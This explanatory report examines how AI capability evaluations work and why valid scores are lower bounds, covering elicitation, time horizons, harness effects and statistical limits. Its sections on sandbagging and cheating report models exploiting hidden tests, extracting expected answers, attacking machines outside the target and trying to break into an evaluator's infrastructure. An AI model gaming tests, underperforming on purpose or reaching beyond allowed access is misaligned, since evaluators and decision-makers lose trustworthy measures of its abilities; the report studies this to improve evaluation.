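# Capability test scores as lower bounds, and what agreement between evaluators shows about an AI model's limits

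## What capability tests measure and how their scores are read

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do under stated conditions. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, scores its attempts and reports a number. Most of the models tested are large language models, which generate text and, with suitable software, can also run commands, write code and browse the web. Developers and governments use this score when deciding whether to release a model, who should have access to it and what safeguards it needs.

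The evaluations that matter most in such decisions test for abilities that could do severe harm. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, developers typically test whether a model could help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks or carry out AI research on its own. Developers run many of these tests themselves. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent organisations such as METR run others. METR, a research non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025.

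### How a test works

AISI's test of hacking skill has the parts that most evaluations share. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) describes a suite of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so AISI runs it inside a harness (often called a scaffold), the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns during a test. The model issues a command, the harness carries it out and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

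One such limit is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write on a task before the run stops. Models break text into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task, which it calls relatively low. In a separate exercise with simulated company networks, it allows up to 100 million and expects that performance would probably still improve beyond that. The institute keeps the small budget so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the resulting scores understate what they can do.

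Elicitation covers everything an evaluator does to get a model's best performance, including prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on examples), larger budgets and repeated attempts. It matters because models often fail for trivial reasons. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines are old by the field's standards, but their way of sorting failures is still useful. METR called some failures spurious, such as when the harness accidentally cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds or submits an unchecked answer with plenty of its budget left. A bug fix or a little training removes these. Other failures seemed real, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept with no obvious remedy. METR also recognised trade-offs. For example, checking every step may help a model on one task but make it run out of tokens before it finishes another. These categories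 were informed guesses, and METR acknowledged that it had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into such groups.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current routine, which follows the same idea. Staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, choose a harness and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six independent times on each task in the full suite, for about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model cheated and check that it had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

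Another team could make nearly all of these choices differently and get a different score from the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI evaluations, concludes that a claim about a model's abilities, made without describing the elicitation, is only a claim about a testing configuration.

Elicitation is harder if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on a test. METR looked for sandbagging in GPT-5 by having AI systems review the model's reasoning, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The same review found many cases of cheating, which can raise a score. Sandbagging is harder to check for in more recent models. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can tell a test from real use and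 change their behaviour accordingly. OpenAI's own report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a test could sandbag, but recognition alone is not evidence that it did.

### Time horizons

A score of 60% means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that is easier to interpret, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, most often 50%, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans.

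To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times their successful attempts. The model attempts the same tasks. Analysts then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, on the assumption that success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. In METR's original form, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examine in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is

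log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂(t)

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the model's general strength, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks lengthen. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, and the horizon shrinks by a factor of 2 to the power 1.39/β. With β at 0.7, a value picked only for illustration, that factor is about four: a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. Both numbers describe the same model on the same day.

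Nguyen and Fithian give the example of GPT-4, which has a 50% time horizon of about 4 minutes. This means it succeeds roughly half the time on software tasks that take a person 4 minutes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that by April 2026 METR had put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. The model is typically several times faster than a human on tasks that it completes. It also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's first figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Time horizons also vary with the kind of task. When METR applied the method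 to visual computer use, time horizons were 40 to 100 times lower than on software (METR, 2026).

AISI reports such a result in a way worth imitating, by stating the figure and its conditions in the same sentence. It estimates the 80% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes of expert time, and specifies that this holds for AISI's own set-up, a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and only hacking tasks that resemble those in the suite. If any of those conditions changed, the figure could be quite different.

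Test suites have lagged behind the models they test. METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. Its November 2026 update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

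### What a safety decision needs to know

Someone making a decision about a model wants to know whether it has a dangerous ability and, if tests did not find one, whether they can be confident that the model lacks it. These two questions call for different evidence.

Developers usually ask both questions about a capability threshold, a level of ability that they fix in advance and that would call for stronger safeguards. In its November 2026 report, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, which it assessed alongside Astra, does not. The first finding is a claim that an ability is present, and the second is a claim that it is absent.

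A model that breaks into a target system during a test has shown that it can break into that system, so a valid score is a lower bound on the model's ability, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) put it in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Whether the model would do so unprompted is a separate question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ability from propensity, the tendency to use an ability harmfully, and points out that completing a task in a test is little evidence of when a system would attempt it.

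Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one, because the claim covers people and methods that the test never included. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes the usual workaround, in which a team of testers stands in for a later user who might try to get dangerous work out of the model. The conclusion then depends on how well the testers represent that user. The Frontier Model Forum is fairly hopeful that well-designed tests can support such a claim. Suppose experts believe that novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skill. A developer can test whether the model gets novices past that obstacle. If it does not, the Forum would accept this as a way to establish that the risk is low enough even without safeguards.

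*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more sceptical, saying that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to run deeper tests, with prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, whenever its preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The paper gives the developer only half marks for elicitation because it listed sensible techniques without showing that they match the effort a real attacker would make.

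Gaps in testing create uncertainty, but they do not prove that a dangerous hidden ability exists, a point that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also makes. They are not a reason to assume the worst about every model.

### Estimates and bounds

An estimate is a best guess at an unknown quantity, and it can be too high or too low. A bound limits the quantity on one side only. Judging a river's depth by eye gives an estimate. If someone pushes a two-metre pole straight down and does not touch the bottom, they have a lower bound. The river is at least two metres deep, and it could be much deeper. An upper bound would rule out every depth above some figure.

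Published time horizons are uncertain estimates. METR's error bars are usually about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and measured again, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable human timing for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's value instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move time horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

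Lee reports that METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14 and a half hours, with a confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 5 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because a test suite locates a model's limit between tasks it can do and tasks it cannot, and this model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

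The lower end of such an interval can itself serve as a lower bound, with some stated chance of being wrong. But the interval describes the model only with one evaluator's harness and token budget. It accounts for luck in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not for what a better harness or ten times the tokens would have added. So a figure of 6 hours can be both a two-sided estimate of how the model performs in a given test and something closer to a one-sided bound on how well it could perform with more help.

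When an ability is judged against a threshold, a lower bound above the threshold shows that the model has the ability, but one below it leaves the question open, however precise the bound is. Showing that the ability is absent requires an upper bound below the threshold.

### Three evaluators and one model

Suppose three evaluators independently test the same model on software tasks and report 50% time horizons of 5.8, 6.0 and 6.1 hours. These scores are within about 5% of one another, much closer than one would expect from METR's usual error bars.

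A reader naturally concludes from the three scores that the model's limit is about 6 hours, just as we trust a hill's measured height more when three surveyors get nearly the same result. An official applying an 8-hour threshold might then decide that the model falls safely below it. The rest of this report is about whether agreement between evaluators can support that conclusion.

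## Why a valid score is a lower bound, and when a score overstates

The three evaluators who put a model's time horizon at about 6 hours have shown a good deal about what it can do and much less about what it can't. The argument for reading their scores this way is short:

1. If a model genuinely completes a task, it can do that task, at least with the prompt, tools and budget it had.
2. If it fails, it has failed with one prompt, one set of tools and one budget. It might succeed with others.
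3. Nobody can try every prompt, every tool and every budget.

So a score puts a floor (a lower bound) under the model's capability and leaves the top open.

One success shows that a model has an ability, but failures show that it lacks the ability only if evaluators have tried every way of using the model.

Barnett and Thiergart made this argument in 2024, writing that a successful test "conclusively establishes" an ability. They argued that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has got the best out of a model. Their example was GPT-4 Turbo, whose success rate at exploiting a set of software flaws rose from 5% to 71% when another team gave it a better harness. They also pointed to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt. A model that fails at one step of a dangerous procedure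 might succeed if its prompt included the right manual.

Failure to find an ability is still evidence that a model lacks it. Barnett and Thiergart claim only that a failure is not strong evidence on its own. Its strength depends on how likely the testers were to find the ability if it was there. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If the testers would find it 80% of the time when it exists, and they don't find it, the chance drops to about 17%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, the chance drops to about 41%. However, evaluators seldom know their own detection rate.

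### The ceiling depends on who is trying

A model's "true ceiling" means nothing unless the term specifies limits on training and the harness. With unlimited computing power and data, a skilled team could keep training a weak model until it was in effect a different and much stronger one. If the harness were unrestricted, a programmer could write the whole solution into a tool that the model only had to call. Every model would then have the same ceiling, which wouldn't help anyone make a decision about a particular model.

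The solution is to define the ceiling for a particular resource class, meaning the skill, money, time, access and tools that somebody brings to the model. For example, the ceiling could be the highest success rate on AISI's hacking tasks that one competent programmer could get in a month, with $10,000 and ordinary paid access. That quantity is reasonably definite, even though nobody knows its value.

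In symbols, let E(R) be all the ways of using the model that are open to people in resource class R. Let s(e) be the model's success rate on a fixed set of tasks when someone uses it in way e. The ceiling is then

C(R) = the largest s(e) for any e in E(R)

An evaluator tries one elicitation method, e₀, and measures the score s(e₀). If e₀ is in E(R), then s(e₀) can't exceed C(R), so the score is a lower bound on C(R). The difference, C(R) − s(e₀), is the elicitation gap, which can be zero.

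The condition that e₀ is in E(R) matters in practice. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators could test a version of the model that has had no safety training, or fine-tune it for the dangerous task. If the model then succeeds, the result is a lower bound for a foreign intelligence service that steals the model and can do the same, but not for a member of the public whose version refuses. They also expect evaluators to be better than amateurs at drawing out the model's abilities, but perhaps not better than states. An upper bound for human users would not cover a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

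Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good scale. One more degree Celsius always means the same amount of "hotter", but Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A score can still be a lower bound, because "at least" requires only an order from worse to better. The problem is more serious for measuring the size of the elicitation gap. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Two gaps with the same difference in hours, or the same ratio, may therefore take very different amounts of improvement to close.

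Even the order of difficulty is approximate, since a model that completes one of METR's 6-hour tasks may still fail some shorter ones. GPT-5, for example, had a mixed record on two-hour tasks. The runs directly show only that the model completed certain tasks. The "6 hours" figure summarizes its successes and failures, and it relies on the fitted curve.

Some researchers use "upper bound" for what this report calls a lower bound. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* for testing AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) on a few long, messy, real-world jobs. People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The paper calls this "upper-bound elicitation" because the aim is to find an agent's best performance rather than its average.

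In the team's first trial, an agent had to build a simple iOS app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded after one avoidable human intervention, when it forgot where some credentials were. The attempt cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was spent on development and the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. This result may well be better than an average run, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what agents can do, because a later attempt could go better or cost less. Since a person helped, the result is a lower bound for an agent with a human helper, which is a different resource class from an agent alone.

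### Cheating

All of this assumes that the success was genuine. If it wasn't, the score may be too high, and then it isn't a floor.

METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model's interim submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

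| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The three figures differ only in how METR treated the cheating runs, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

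Counting the cheating runs as failures best preserves the reading of the score as a lower bound. The model may have been able to do those tasks honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low, but an underestimate is still a valid lower bound. This does require METR to have caught the cheating, and ordinary uncertainty still extends the interval down to 5 hours. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it never did. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which helps explain why the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

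The shortcuts METR described led to hidden tests and expected answers, which a real target wouldn't have, so using them doesn't show that a model could succeed against one. Some other cheating arguably should count, because a criminal who wants a file doesn't care whether the model got it by the intended route.

METR still had to assess GPT-5.6 Sol's risk, so it used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research.

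In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model checked for cheating had tried to cheat in some of AISI's hacking tests. In these tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated system, while following rules about what it may attack. To cheat, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target and probed the test software in case it leaked the answer. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1%.

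These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't show how far any score was too high. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheat has gone undetected. That is good evidence that cheating hasn't inflated the published scores, though AISI expects detection to get harder as models improve. Asking models about their behaviour is not a reliable check. When AISI did so, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI used another language model to monitor all the runs, but it misses some cases, so the cheating rates are also lower bounds.

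### Leaked tasks, faulty grading and lucky runs

A model can also do well on a test by remembering answers it saw in training. Kapoor and colleagues note that tasks from prominent benchmarks often leak into training data, directly or in close paraphrase.

Training on tasks that only resemble the test is a less clear case. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that a developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on hacking contests. According to the post, METR had only six tasks in the range from two to four hours, most of them from such contests, and descriptions of the tasks were public. This shows that developers had an opportunity, but not that any of them used it. A model trained this way might well become good at hacking contests, and its successes would be real, but it would be a mistake to treat its score as a lower bound on its ability to do software work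 in general.

Graders make mistakes too. Suppose a grading program wrongly passes a fraction f of failed attempts and never rejects a good one. A model with a true success rate of p will then get a measured rate, on average, of

q = p + f(1 − p)

If the grader passes 10% of failed attempts (f = 10%), a measured rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of about 22%, and a model that solved nothing would score 10%. This error inflates low scores the most, which is a problem because the first sign of a dangerous ability is likely to be a low score. If the grader's only mistake is rejecting good work, the score is still a lower bound, though further below the true rate.

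The analysis after the test can also go wrong. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in how it had fitted its curves. Correcting it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR noted that its results were becoming more sensitive to such analysis choices as models approached the top of its task suite.

Reporting only the best of many runs can be fair or misleading, depending on whether a user could tell which run was the good one. A hacker usually can, because the model either gets into the system or doesn't. If it succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. For someone who can make fifty attempts, 92% is a valid lower bound, provided the evaluator also reports the number of attempts. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting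 results this way, or as success per dollar, because a single success shows that something is feasible but is weak evidence of what a typical attempt would produce.

Suppose a developer runs a 100-question test 20 times on a model that has an even chance of getting each question right. The scores will average about 50, but by luck the best of the 20 will typically be about 59. Users can't count on 59, because the expected score on a new run is still 50. Much the same thing happens when an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the test itself and reports the best score. METR guards against this by choosing a harness on a separate development set.

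### Tidy tasks and real work

A genuine success on a test may not carry over to the work people care about. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes this objection using METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Software can score every METR task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. The model doesn't have to coordinate or compete with other agents. It seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and few tasks penalise mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

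METR's November 2026 update gives this objection some support. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The same month, Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* estimated the size of the gap, using data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI agents working on tasks inside the two companies. He calculated that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The time horizons he takes from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

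Those multiples need some care, partly because Naam inferred his benchmark figures rather than taking them directly from METR's measurements. He used the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, and a rule of thumb that a gain of about five index points doubles the time horizon. METR's task lengths also reflect the pace of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, that would explain all but a factor of about three of the OpenAI multiple. He also adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

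The choice of an 80% success rate matters too. Naam's OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026), a news report on that publication, gives an estimated success rate in October of 46% for tasks that take people two to four hours. Agents that complete nearly half of such tasks, but reach 80% only on 15-minute tasks, are probably failing for reasons other than length. One reason seems to be the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

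The best reply to Naam is that he is comparing two different sets of tasks. METR chose tasks that software could grade, while OpenAI's researchers give the model whatever tasks they think worth delegating. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise from 23% in March to 46% in October may reflect changes in which tasks the researchers chose. A model could have a time horizon of 9 hours on METR's tasks and 16 minutes on OpenAI's, and both figures could be right. A smaller shift occurred when METR enlarged its own suite. Its estimates for some models changed by more than half, and METR thought it likely that the new tasks had a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

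So a benchmark score is a lower bound for tasks like those in the benchmark. Applying that bound to other work takes separate evidence, and Naam's figures are a good reason not to assume it holds there. Those figures are not an upper bound on performance in real work either, since researchers with a job to finish presumably don't try a dozen prompts to find the one that works best. A test can also understate an agent's ability. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent able to do a job may fail a test because it runs into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) or a limit on how often it can use a service.

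### How many successes are enough

Even a genuine success on the right kind of task leaves open how often the model would repeat it. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 independent runs. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 30%, but a weaker model could have had a lucky day. To find a lower limit, one looks for the rate p at which such a good result would turn up only 5% of the time:

P(3 or more successes in 10 runs, given p) = 0.05

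The answer is about 0.087. Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% lower limit, because someone who always calculates limits this way will set them too high at most 5% of the time. The ten runs therefore support the claim that the model succeeds at least about 9% of the time, which is much weaker than a claim of 30%.

With no successes at all, the same reasoning gives an upper limit. If a model fails 30 times out of 30, one looks for the rate at which such a bad result would turn up only 5% of the time:

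(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

This gives a limit of about 9.5%. Each limit in the table below comes from the same method.

| Successes | Runs | Lower limit on success rate | Upper limit on success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8.7% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 3.7% | 50.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| 0 | 6 | 0% | 39.3% |
| 0 | 30 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 1.0% |

With so few runs, misjudging even one makes a large difference. If a reviewer finds that one of the three successes was a cheat and counts it as a failure, the lower limit falls from 8.7% to 3.7%. The row for six runs is relevant to METR's tests, which run a model six times on each task. A model that fails all six could still have a success rate of nearly 40% on that task, which is one reason to pool many tasks before drawing conclusions.

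A model can fail a task 30 times in a row and still be able to do it. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail every attempt in about three out of four 30-attempt tests, yet someone who ran it 300 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Thirty straight failures put a 95% upper confidence limit of 9.5% on the success rate, which is little reassurance for a task where one success does serious harm.

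The limit also applies only to that model under the same protocol (tasks, prompt, harness and token budget). Another 3,000 runs without a success would lower the limit to about 0.1%. But the model may have a different success rate with a better prompt or a larger token budget, and none of these runs would put a limit on that rate.

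## How far measured scores have risen with more effort

Evaluators can't measure an elicitation gap directly, because they don't know the highest score the model could reach. But they sometimes test a model again with a better harness, more attempts or more money. If the score rises from 20% to 60%, the first test understated what the model could do with those resources by at least 40 points.

Two scores are directly comparable when the model and the tasks stay the same and only the testing method changes. Many of the best-known examples don't quite meet that standard.

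### Early cases

The GPT-4 Turbo result that Barnett and Thiergart cited came from Project Naptime, which Google's security researchers published in June 2024. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 had tested whether language models could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, and GPT-4 Turbo had scored 5%. Google's team gave the same model a debugger, a Python interpreter and a tool for browsing code. With repeated attempts, its score on the same tasks reached 100%. The extra attempts account for part of the rise.

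Later in 2024, Palisade Research reported 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises at roughly high-school level. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. Palisade used a plain agent that could plan, run standard tools and try each exercise several times. The earlier teams used different models, so the scores are not directly comparable. The exercises are now too easy to be much use for testing current models.

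In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues tried to put such gains on a common scale by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques they studied, such as better prompting and tool use, matched the effect of more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a 20-fold increase. Their figures came largely from papers that introduced the techniques, so they probably leave out many techniques that didn't work, which researchers seldom write papers about.

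### Two harnesses on the same day

The clearest recent case involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can keep using it. ARC Prize tested the model with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

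| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the model's best results with the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses, respectively, but those two runs used different effort levels. At equal effort, the score with the Provider Adapter harness is 36 to 80 points higher. The model scored near the maximum with that harness at every effort level, so almost all of the variation in the gap comes from its scores with the Standard harness.

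The higher scores required neither more money nor unusual access. At maximum effort, the run with the Provider Adapter cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 for the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use. The 98.6% is therefore a lower bound for a fairly ordinary resource class, paying developers who use the documented features.

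OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the model's low scores to the official harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. As a result, the model was working out each game afresh on every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text.

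OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score. But ARC Prize later found a large gain from the same kind of change with Astra, which makes OpenAI's result easier to believe.

ARC Prize kept its Standard harness minimal so that it could compare models under identical conditions. A test can rank models fairly and still be a poor guide to what any one of them can do. TNW notes that many launch-day articles, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

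TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared all the levels with a harness built by Nvidia, but it gives no details of the set-up. A model that clears every level can still score below 100%, because the score also depends on how many actions it used.

### More money and more attempts

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none.

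Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

Epoch changed the budget, the harness and the number of attempts, so the rise from two to five is not a like-for-like comparison. An accident in the benchmark run allows a cleaner one. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. In that extra time, Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had posed by 1931, at a cost of $405. Epoch left this result out of the official score because it was over budget.

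The same attempts, with the same model and harness, solved two problems at $300 and three at about $550. If the software had charged the right prices, the third would have been recorded as a failure. The comparison is slightly imperfect because Astra could see its remaining budget and paced itself by that incorrect figure.

Astra solved the other two problems only in the additional attempts, each in one attempt out of three. Epoch also ran it between two and five times on each of 56 of the remaining problems, 172 attempts in all, and it solved none of them. These failures are weak evidence of what Astra can't solve, because it would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time on a problem it could solve in a third of attempts. Astra may be able to solve some of the 56 at the same cost.

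The Lean requirement may also hide some ability, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to formalise it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

By late October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. More of the problems were therefore solvable than the first tests suggested, but we can't infer from the count how many the version of Astra that Epoch tested could have solved.

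Sometimes a model hasn't shown an ability only because nobody has asked it to try. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a claim that two models already on sale also proved one of Astra's ten results in an ordinary chat window, after OpenAI had announced it. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because knowing that a problem has a solution, and that an AI system found it, helps people choose what to ask.

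### When extra effort added little

In February, METR (2026) tested two coding harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found no clear improvement over its own simpler harnesses, even though both companies had put a great deal of work into theirs. METR compared the results by bootstrapping, which means recalculating them many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's basic loop in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's harness in only 14.5%.

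METR also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million to see whether the smaller budget had been limiting it, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

These results don't prove that the harnesses are equally good. METR's error bars are wide enough to hide a moderate difference, and its versions of the two tools were imperfect. Codex, for instance, sometimes ended a run by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there. Both tools are mostly for people who check in on the work, but nobody does so in METR's tasks. Still, METR had found no major gains in its earlier trials with other models either.

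*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports a similar null result in mathematics. Its benchmark consists of 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. On a random sample of 100, giving models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers did not change accuracy, and neither did a more complex harness that could delegate work to copies of the model. But accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending.

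Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30% of the conjectures in the full set with a simple harness. An earlier system from Google DeepMind, which used a much more elaborate search, had solved 9% at a similar cost per solution. The earlier system also used an older model, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the harness, though Adamczewski leans toward thinking the simple harness was better.

The harness mattered a lot on ARC-AGI-3 and little here, probably because ARC Prize's Standard harness took away the models' memory of their own reasoning, which they normally have. METR's harness already supplied the essentials, and its staff had fixed the obvious faults, so a more elaborate harness had less to add. If this explanation is right, the gain from more effort depends heavily on what was wrong with the first test.

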